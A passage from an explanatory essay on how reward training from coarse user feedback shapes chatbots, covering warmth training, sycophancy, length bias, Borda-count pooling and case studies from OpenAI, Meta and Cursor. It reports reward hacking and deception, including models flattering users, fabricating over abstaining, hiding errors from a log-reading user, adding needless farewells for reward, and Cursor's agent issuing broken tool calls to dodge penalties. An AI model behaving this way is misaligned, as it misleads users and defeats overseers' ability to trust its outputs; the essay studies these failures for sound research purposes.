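| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average rise was 7.43 points. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages.) The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

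When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', so the training increased flattery as well as fabrication. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of its researchers' study says that most models asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack will call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". A user who knew better would probably report a factual error, and the report would not indicate a change of tone.

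Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- The training might have damaged the models generally. But they scored about as well as before on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- The warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 6.99 points.
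- Any retraining on these conversations might have had the same effect. They trained three of the models on "cold" rewrites, which were direct, concise and neutral, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

Simply instructing a model to be warm also cost some accuracy, though less consistently than training did.

This is strong evidence that a plausible response to complaints of "too cold" can make a model less accurate, but weaker evidence that warmth and accuracy must conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the tension genuine because it appeared across models and methods, but they don't claim that every way of adding warmth would produce it. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give. A single reply can sympathise with the tenant about her boiler and tell her that she still owes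 the rent, but a model may need training on enough such replies to learn that kindness doesn't require agreement.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training also made models easier to jailbreak, that is, to manipulate into breaking their rules. (Ibrahim and colleagues, using a different test, had seen no change in refusals of harmful requests.) Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. They report that this data led to fewer jailbreaks, so at least some of the harm came from the choice of examples. They did not measure factual accuracy, so the accuracy cost might be harder to remove.

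### Flattery and needless disagreement

Training a model not to flatter users can also make it too quick to disagree. Suppose a developer collects cases in which the model agreed with a mistaken user and rewards it for disagreeing. If every user in the training set is wrong, a model that contradicts everyone gets a perfect score. The developer also has to include users who are right and reward the model for agreeing with them.

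How much this matters depends on how often users are right. If 80 out of 100 users who state an opinion are right, a model that agrees with everyone gives 20 bad answers. Suppose that after training it contradicts 18 of the 20 mistaken users, but also some of the 80 who are right. If it contradicts more than 18 of those 80 (22.5%), it gives more bad answers than it did before training.

A test can omit the same cases as the training set. Ibrahim and colleagues added only false beliefs to their questions, so a model that habitually contradicted users would have scored better on that part of the test. This suited their purpose of detecting flattery, but a developer using the same test to judge a fix for flattery would also need questions with correct beliefs added.

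Most of this conflict seems avoidable. When Vennemeyer and colleagues strengthened sycophantic agreement inside a model, its agreement with correct users barely changed, so one can change without the other. The conflict is harder to avoid when the model doesn't know who is right. If the tenant says that the law changed last month and the model can't check, agreeing risks endorsing a mistake and disagreeing risks correcting someone who is better informed. The model can say that it doesn't know, but then it again has to choose between guessing and declining.

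### Brevity and accuracy

The evidence on short answers is less direct and mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. At that rate, halving an 877-character answer would be associated with about 1.4 points more errors, a small difference, and the link may not be causal. The 3% drop on one evaluation that came with Claude Code's word limit is more direct evidence that brevity can reduce performance. But Zhang and colleagues found that wordy replies from older models were less accurate than brief ones. The "cold" models also learned a more concise style with little or no loss of accuracy, though their tone changed too, so the effect of concision alone is unclear.

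These results are easier to reconcile if it matters which words the model drops. Some of the text in an answer may be the steps the model uses to reach its conclusion. In 2023, GPT-4 was much better at identifying prime numbers when it wrote out its steps than when it gave only a verdict. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which announced a new default model for ChatGPT, includes a more recent example in which a user uploads some algebra and asks whether it looks okay. The model begins "Yes - this is correct", then checks the user's solution in the original equation, finds that it fails, traces the error to an earlier step and solves the problem properly. If a length limit had cut the reply off after the first line, the user would have been told that the wrong solution was correct.

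Many current models reason separately before they reply, so a developer can shorten the reply without shortening the reasoning. Shortening the reply should then reduce accuracy less, provided the model uses the reasoning to check its answer. But a shorter reply can still omit detail that a user needs, such as the warning to the tenant about eviction. No single length suits both her and a user who already knows the risk, so a developer who sets one length for everybody will disappoint some users, however good the model is.

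### Releases that improved several things at once

OpenAI has reported several releases that improved on one failure without worsening another, which suggests that these conflicts can be avoided. In the system card for GPT-5, a safety report on the model, OpenAI described significant progress in reducing fabrication and flattery and in following instructions. It also published figures for two later updates to ChatGPT's default model.

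| Release | Fabrication on conversations users had flagged for factual errors | Fabrication on medicine, law and finance | Other reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Down 22.5% with web search, 9.6% without | Down 26.8% with web search, 19.7% without | Fewer needless refusals and caveats |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Down 37.3% | Down 52.5% | Shorter answers, fewer needless questions |

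The first row is from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which directly links the changes to users' complaints that the previous model refused questions it could safely answer and sounded preachy. OpenAI reports that fabrication fell, which suggests that fewer refusals don't always mean more guessing. OpenAI has kept the measure for later models. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section on performance in cases that users flagged.

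The figures are hard to interpret. All of them are relative, so a 37.3% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 25% or from 4% to 2.5%. The flagged conversations are ones in which an earlier model got something wrong, so a later model can look better on them just because it has different weaknesses. They also include only errors that somebody noticed. OpenAI gives no figure for the fall in refusals, so outsiders can't compare the size of the two improvements.

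GPT-5.5 Instant's shorter answers may account for some of the gain. OpenAI counts inaccurate claims, and a shorter answer usually makes fewer claims. In one of OpenAI's examples, the new model used 30.2% fewer words. If every answer had shrunk by that much, and the number of claims with it, a 37.3% drop in inaccurate claims would mean that the share of claims that were wrong fell by only about 10%. On the medical, legal and financial prompts, that share would have fallen by about 32%. The true average reduction in length could be quite different, but a developer should know it before attributing the gain to better knowledge.

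Even after these discounts, joint improvement is plausible, and it is compatible with the trade-off between guessing and declining. In the example of the 100 questions, if a search tool raised the model's accuracy and confidence on the middle group from 70% to 95% and the threshold stayed at 50%, seven or eight wrong answers would become right, and the model would decline no more often than before. Better information eases the trade-off, but the developer must still decide whether the model should guess or decline on the 30 questions it probably can't answer.

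Needless policy refusals leave even more room for improvement, because a model can stop refusing harmless questions without knowing any more about the world. But reducing these refusals can conflict with safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* notes that the model's system card shows some safety trade-offs alongside the reported gains. A more precise rule can reduce both needless refusals and unsafe answers, but some requests look the same whether the person asking is harmless or dangerous, and the developer has to choose which mistake to risk with them.

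## What a single reward score learns from mixed complaints

When complaints go straight into a reward model, its scores determine the trade-offs between fabrication and abstention, and between brevity and completeness, without a developer deciding them. The model can fit its data perfectly and still score the worse answer higher, because users notice some failures more than others, because the data leaves out the reasons for their reactions, or because users want different things.

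### Users penalise what they can see

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to avoid thumbs-downs, and its users catch 20% of fabrications. They press thumbs-down on half of the fabrications they catch and on 2% of those they miss, since an answer can annoy people for other reasons. They also press it on 30% of abstentions, which anyone can see. (These rates are invented, and higher than those in the earlier table to keep the arithmetic simple.) The share of fabrications that draw a thumbs-down is then

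0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.116

or 11.6%. Abstaining costs the model more than twice as much as making something up, so training favours making things up. If users catch a share d of fabrications, the two cost the same when

0.50d + 0.02(1 − d) = 0.30

which gives a d of about 0.58. Users would have to catch 58% of fabrications, nearly three times as many as they do, before abstaining became the better choice.

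That assumes every guess is wrong. If half the guesses are right, and right answers draw a thumbs-down 2% of the time, then even users who catch every error would give guesses a thumbs-down 26% of the time. Guessing would still score better than abstaining, which draws a thumbs-down 30% of the time.

This calculation does not measure harm, so the model loses no more reward for inventing a drug dose than for inventing a film date if users catch and report the two equally often.

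Training can turn a modest gap in scores into a large change in behaviour. Suppose an answer's score is minus the log-odds of a thumbs-down. Fabricating then scores 2.03 and abstaining 0.85, a difference of 1.18. The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the starting model, with β as the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, the odds of fabricating rather than abstaining are e^(1.18/β) times what they were at the start. If the model began by doing each half the time, it ends up fabricating 77% of the time when β is 1 and almost always when β is 0.1.

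The 20% figure can also average over obvious and subtle fabrications. Suppose a fifth are obvious and users catch 80% of them, but only 5% of the rest. Users still catch 20% overall, but obvious fabrications draw a thumbs-down 40.4% of the time and subtle ones 4.4%. If the reward model can distinguish the two, it will teach the chatbot to prefer abstaining to obvious fabrication, but not to subtle fabrication. Complaints about fabrication would fall, and the developer might conclude that the chatbot had become more truthful.

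Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general version of this result. They model a person who sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whichever behaviour seems better. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the behaviour that looks best to that person. If that behaviour is not the best one, the system must make its work look better than it is, give up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or both.

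Their toy examples resemble fabrication and verbosity. In one, an agent installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the agent can hide error messages. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a silent log, the agent learns to hide its failures. In their experiments, this stopped at the level of suspicion they had calculated. In the other example, the log is normally silent after a successful installation. If the user is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to produce long logs that the user would rather not read. These are tiny simulations with a mathematical model of the user, so they support the reasoning but don't show how common either problem is.

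### Length gets the credit for helpfulness

The second problem remains even if users notice everything. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that satisfaction with an answer follows

satisfaction = −0.1 × length + 1.0 × helpfulness

with length in hundreds of words. Users slightly dislike length for its own sake. But longer answers tend to contain more of what people need, so helpfulness rises by 0.3 on average with each extra hundred words. If the data records length and satisfaction but not helpfulness, the best-fitting weight on length is

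−0.1 + 1.0 × 0.3 = +0.2

The sign has flipped. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, because length gets the credit for a cause that the data left out.

The +0.2 is accurate for the old answers, since the longer ones did satisfy people more. But it becomes wrong when training uses it to change the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot adds 300 words of padding, its score rises by 0.6 while the user's satisfaction falls by 0.3.

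Mixed complaints can also cause the opposite error. Suppose length makes no difference to users, each fabrication lowers their satisfaction by 2, and each extra hundred words brings 0.1 more fabrications on average. If the data doesn't record which complaints were about fabrication, length gets a weight of −0.2 per hundred words. The developer would mistake users' objection to fabrication for a preference for shorter answers.

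A real reward model takes the whole answer as input, and if it judged helpfulness well, it could rely less on length. But some of what makes an answer good isn't in the text. The tenant's answer doesn't show whether the cited section of the housing act exists, or whether she already knew that she could be evicted. A reward model can count words much more easily than it can check a statute, so it may use length in place of whatever it fails to judge.

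Partial information about quality doesn't solve the problem either. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which people's preferences depend only on content, but a hidden factor affects both content and length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content. It learns to give length a positive weight, so a chatbot could raise its score just by adding words.

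In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) separate two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight. Preferred answers may have more of it on average, or it may correlate with real quality, as length does in the example above. Their analysis covers direct preference optimisation, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The mathematics applies to models much simpler than a real chatbot, in which the log of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features.

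### Users who want different things

A reward model usually isn't given information about who gave a rating or what they were judging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the feedback but isn't available to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, and the reason for a complaint is another, since one person may judge an answer by its accuracy and the next by its tone.

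They prove that ordinary preference learning combines these hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred over another answer, and the reward model ranks answers by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

In an invented example of what can go wrong, five users rank three answers to the tenant's question. All three answers give the same verdict, but one is plain, one adds flattery, and one adds both flattery and padding.

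| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Plain | Flattering | Flattering and padded |
| Two | Flattering | Flattering and padded | Plain |

The plain answer beats each of the others by three votes to two. But the flattering answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the plain one and 100% with the padded one, so it has the highest average win rate, at 70%, compared with 60% for the plain answer and 20% for the padded one. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these results gives scores of about 1.55 for the flattering answer, 1.24 for the plain one and 0 for the padded one. These scores imply that the flattering answer beats the plain one 58% of the time, although it actually won only 40%.

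The voting pattern comes from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), where five people choose between colours. In the tenant's case, nobody ranks the padded answer first, yet removing it would make the plain answer win by three to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-duplicates among the Borda count's known faults. A developer who samples many variations on a flattering answer could therefore change which style wins without any user changing their mind.

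Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that users could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three who like plain answers claimed to prefer padded flattery to unpadded flattery, the plain answer would rank first. Few users are likely to work this out, but people running an organised campaign might.

Comparisons also lose the strength of people's feelings. Suppose 80% of tenants already know that they could be evicted for withholding rent, and a warning costs each of them 1 point of satisfaction. The other 20% don't know, and the warning is worth 50 points to each of them. On average, the warning is worth

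0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points

but the version without it wins 80% of comparisons. If the warning were worth only 2 points to the minority, the average would be −0.4, and leaving it out would be right. The comparisons would be identical in the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general limit: no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. They add that ignoring strong feelings is sometimes a good thing, because it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

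Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of training a reward model on judgements made for different reasons. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless. They trained one model on the helpfulness judgements, one on the harmlessness judgements, and one on both. They then tested how often each model gave the higher score to an answer in which a chatbot had complied with a jailbreak.

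| Training data | Preferred the jailbroken answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was worse at judging helpfulness than the model trained only on helpfulness, and much worse at rejecting jailbreaks than the model trained only on harmlessness. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a single score can't rank two answers one way for helpfulness and the opposite way for harmlessness. But a developer with two separate scores could have decided how to combine them, for instance by rejecting any harmful answer, however helpful.

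Real reward models don't meet all the conditions of the Borda proof. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model restricted to a weighted sum of features can't reproduce the Borda count, but finds that such a model can still go against majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, that this kind of training respects majorities if only one evaluator labels each comparison. That result may not carry over to chat logs. Two users rarely see the same pair of answers, but a reward model generalises between similar conversations, which in effect pools the votes of different users. The Borda result therefore isn't an exact description of any product, but it is a reason to be wary of pooling.

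### When training amplifies flattery

People rate flattering answers more highly in some experiments, but it doesn't follow that training on their ratings must make a model flatter them more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the answers a model might give into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of

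e^(score/β)

is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. The averages are over the answers that the model would have given before training.

When training is light (a large β), this reduces to comparing the average scores of the two groups. When training is stronger, the exponential gives the highest scores much more weight, and the result can reverse. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while one in ten agreeing answers scores 5 and the rest score 0. The agreeing answers average only 0.5. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, training with a β of 10 reduces this slightly, to 49%. With a β of 1, the rare high-scoring answers dominate and the model agrees 85% of the time. So a developer who tested a lightly trained version could see flattery fall, train the model harder and get much more of it. (The numbers are invented, and with different ones the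 reversal could go the other way.)

Training can only strengthen a tendency the model already has. If the model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, there is little agreement to amplify, even if the reward model would have given it a high score. Training changes the model's responses most where they were already split between agreeing and disagreeing.

The scores come from comparisons, and only those between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create a gap between the two groups. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula can fit the raters' preferences exactly, the agreeing answers get the higher average score if and only if this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the average must also be large enough to outweigh the error.

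It isn't enough for raters to prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth, perhaps because the error there is dangerous and obvious. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095

so light training would reduce flattery. A few cases in which raters almost unanimously reject flattery can outweigh many in which they mildly like it. This is a reason to collect feedback on flattery that users can recognise, though it doesn't help with the kind they take for an independent opinion.

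Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers per prompt grew, flattery increased on the prompts where the scores had favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts.

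So corrective answers scored higher on most prompts. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, because the instructions that produced the two groups of answers may have changed their tone as well as their verdict, and a reward model might give an encouraging style higher scores. The reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so a company's own model could do better or worse.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer. An outside annotator may know that a belief is false, but a user who holds it will tend to mistake agreement for accuracy. They didn't test this. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would produce more flattery than training on paid annotators' judgements, even if both groups liked compliments equally.

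### Would more ratings help?

Companies have millions of ratings, so some individual errors cancel out, such as when people press the wrong button, misread an answer or rate in a bad mood. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning still ranks answers by their average benefit if such errors are independent and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer.

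But users who miss fabrications all err in the same direction. In the first example, 1,000 rated fabrications would let the developer estimate the thumbs-down rate to within about 2 percentage points, and a million would narrow this to 0.06 points. The estimate would converge on 11.6%, still well below the 30% for abstentions. Collecting more ratings would measure users' reactions more precisely, but it wouldn't measure how often the model is wrong.

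Small samples don't explain the formal results either, because most of those results assume unlimited data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* reports another simulation in which the bias of an ordinary regression stays at about 0.31 however large the sample gets, while a method designed to estimate causal effects has almost none. Moya and colleagues likewise conclude that more comparisons of the same kind won't remove a chatbot's reliance on an irrelevant feature.

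Combining ratings from different users can cancel out their opposing opinions, but not a bias they share. If half the users hold one view on a political question and half hold the opposite, their ratings needn't favour either view. But both groups may prefer answers that agree with them. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a reward model can learn that agreement is good from data that is perfectly balanced between the two sides.

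Adding raters who make different errors does help, but it may take many of them. Suppose the company adds fact-checkers who catch 90% of fabrications and report them at the same rate as everyone else. To raise the overall detection rate from 20% to the necessary 58%, the fact-checkers would have to supply about 55% of the ratings. A small expert panel mixed into a large pool of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would barely change the score, so the developer would have to give the panel's ratings extra weight or use them separately.

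### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far real reward models depart from people's preferences. They studied length, flattery, vagueness, jargon and structure (the use of lists). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

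The four reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

They also calculated how strongly a difference in each feature correlated with the preference for an answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, people slightly avoided these features (−0.12), while the reward models clearly favoured them (+0.36).

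The training data offers a partial explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs that the reward models had learned from. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, far more often than in the edited pairs. One would expect this if jargon usually comes with expertise and people dislike jargon once expertise is held constant. But the two sets had different questions and raters, and isolating the jargon may have made it more noticeable. The explanation fits length less well, because people's preference for length was about the same in both sets.

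Reward models scored the flattering version higher slightly less often than people preferred it. But the test treats people's preferences as correct, so it can reveal biases that training added, but not those the raters already had. If people like undeserved agreement, a reward model that favors it just as often will pass. Three general-purpose language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced human raters with such a judge could therefore make flattery worse.

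### Retraining on counterexamples

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs in which only the rejected answer had an unwanted feature. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the one people had rejected. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For structure and jargon, they also added a few hundred ordinary examples.

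The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the results varied a lot between features.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the exaggerated version (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
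|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Agreement with people clearly improves only for vagueness and jargon. The vagueness result calls for some caution because Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves, saying the questions required expert knowledge. They attribute the slight increases for flattery and structure to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did.

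The design makes overcorrection likely, because if a feature appears only in losing answers, the reward model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. Moya and colleagues instead use ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature, and choose the winner at random. Favouring or penalising the feature then doesn't help the reward model predict the winner. Both designs require the developer to know which feature to target, and a thumbs-down alone doesn't identify it.

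Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that deducted points for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels when the same reward model was used without the length penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Their explanation is that reward models give confident answers higher scores and hedging takes words, so a model trained to be brief leaves out expressions of doubt.

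A developer who used this penalty in response to complaints about verbosity would have produced a model that was wrong more often and sounded more confident. Flattery didn't change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people who had been at fault in a conflict. The answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average than the rest, so a reward for brevity might favour them.

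The usual tests of a repaired reward model can't detect this, because they only check how it scores a fixed set of existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the problem elsewhere, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. To tell the difference, the developer has to train a chatbot on the repaired scores, or at least use them to select its answers, and then check the features that the repair didn't target. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, so we don't know whether a chatbot trained on their repaired scores would be less vague or would raise its score in some other way.

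## What happened when models were trained on coarse user feedback

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have each described training a working product on its users' reactions. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, Meta used heart reactions, and Cursor used what programmers did with the code its agent wrote. Each model improved on the measures its company was watching, but also picked up habits that the company then had to remove.

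### GPT-4o and the thumbs reward

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined small changes to its training that had each seemed to help when tested separately. These included better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. In one example, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model answered that it "has potential".

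OpenAI had little warning from its tests. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured flattery. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The two accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's experts objected. OpenAI says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but that they worried more about its tone and style and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users, and that three employees remembered a Slack channel about sycophancy. If OpenAI is right, the testers' warning was itself a coarse signal, because "off" could mean several things. The employees' recollections, if accurate, mean the company had a specific complaint and gave the A/B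 results more weight.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained in public about the flattery. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

It isn't clear why test users liked a model that so many people then disliked. The loudest critics may not have been typical users, or the appeal may have worn off, since compliments become less pleasant with repetition. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) warns that novelty can distort A/B tests of chat models. It also notes that users change their prompts to suit the model, so the two groups in a test may end up asking for different things.

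OpenAI's "early assessment" is that several of the changes may have combined to cause the flattery. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It has also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. OpenAI doesn't report having retrained the model with only the thumbs reward removed, which would show how much that reward mattered.

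Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But their article also gives reason to doubt that the new reward was the only cause. The late March version that OpenAI restored also flattered people, and chief executive Sam Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest one. If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else had made the March version flatter people. However, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in some other way.

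According to that first statement, the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback, and long-term satisfaction would be given more weight. This might not have been enough, because users were also more likely to return the next day to the flattering version. Next-day return is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but it is still short-term, and people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

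OpenAI also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good, and it added tests for flattery. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a separate reward signal when training its next default model. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B figures are better evidence, because the fixed test probably resembles the score used in training.

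Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction, a penalty on answers that agree with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing flattery, so the model otherwise stays as close as possible to the one the original reward would have produced. Like OpenAI's score, the penalty requires the developer to identify flattery separately, because a thumbs rating doesn't identify it.

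### Meta's love reactions

Meta's experiment gives much clearer evidence of cause, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much heart reactions from users counted. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, to predict the probability that a message would get one.

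The researchers combined the reward model for hearts with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that had learned from paid annotators. They kept the weights on those two at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
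| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from below 1% to about 19%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The most visible change in the answers was a more cheerful tone.

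Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages are hard to interpret for a score with no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 between two answers means that annotators would prefer the lower-scoring one about 44% of the time. On average, the version with the highest weight on hearts was noticeably less helpful but far from useless.

The chatbot trained on users' heart reactions developed a strange habit of saying goodbye. People often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot could earn a higher reward by adding a farewell to a conversation that wasn't over. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. When a user typed gibberish, the version with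 the highest weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The reward model had two less visible faults. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, even though users had given some hearts to factual answers they thought were correct. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, but this helped only slightly. They therefore left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to compensate, but unsafe answers still rose by more than a percentage point.

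The researchers knew that training often exploits answer length as a shortcut, so they checked in advance that the heart scores were only weakly related to it. Training changed the length of the chatbot's answers by no more than 2%. The researchers hadn't anticipated the farewells, which they found by reading and comparing the three versions' answers.

Checking the reward model's predictions would not have revealed the problem. Across ten earlier chatbots, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. But none of those chatbots had been trained on the scores, so none had learned to exploit them. After the training, the reward model still predicted at least the direction of the change correctly, since the versions that scored higher received more hearts.

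Han and colleagues addressed the problem by lowering the weight. They saw no repetitive farewells at 0.1, although "bye" was still nearly three times as common as in the baseline. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye could still earn a reward at the end of a conversation but not where it is unnecessary.

### Cursor's Composer

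Programmers give Cursor's agent, Composer, a negative signal when they remove bad code it has written. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid these signals without writing better code. *The agent learns to dodge* (AI Beat, 2026) points out that researchers had often seen this kind of reward hacking in simulations, but here it happened with real users.

The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests an agent uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer was never penalized for a broken call. Suppose success on a task adds 1 point and failure subtracts 1. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, trying scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as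 failures.

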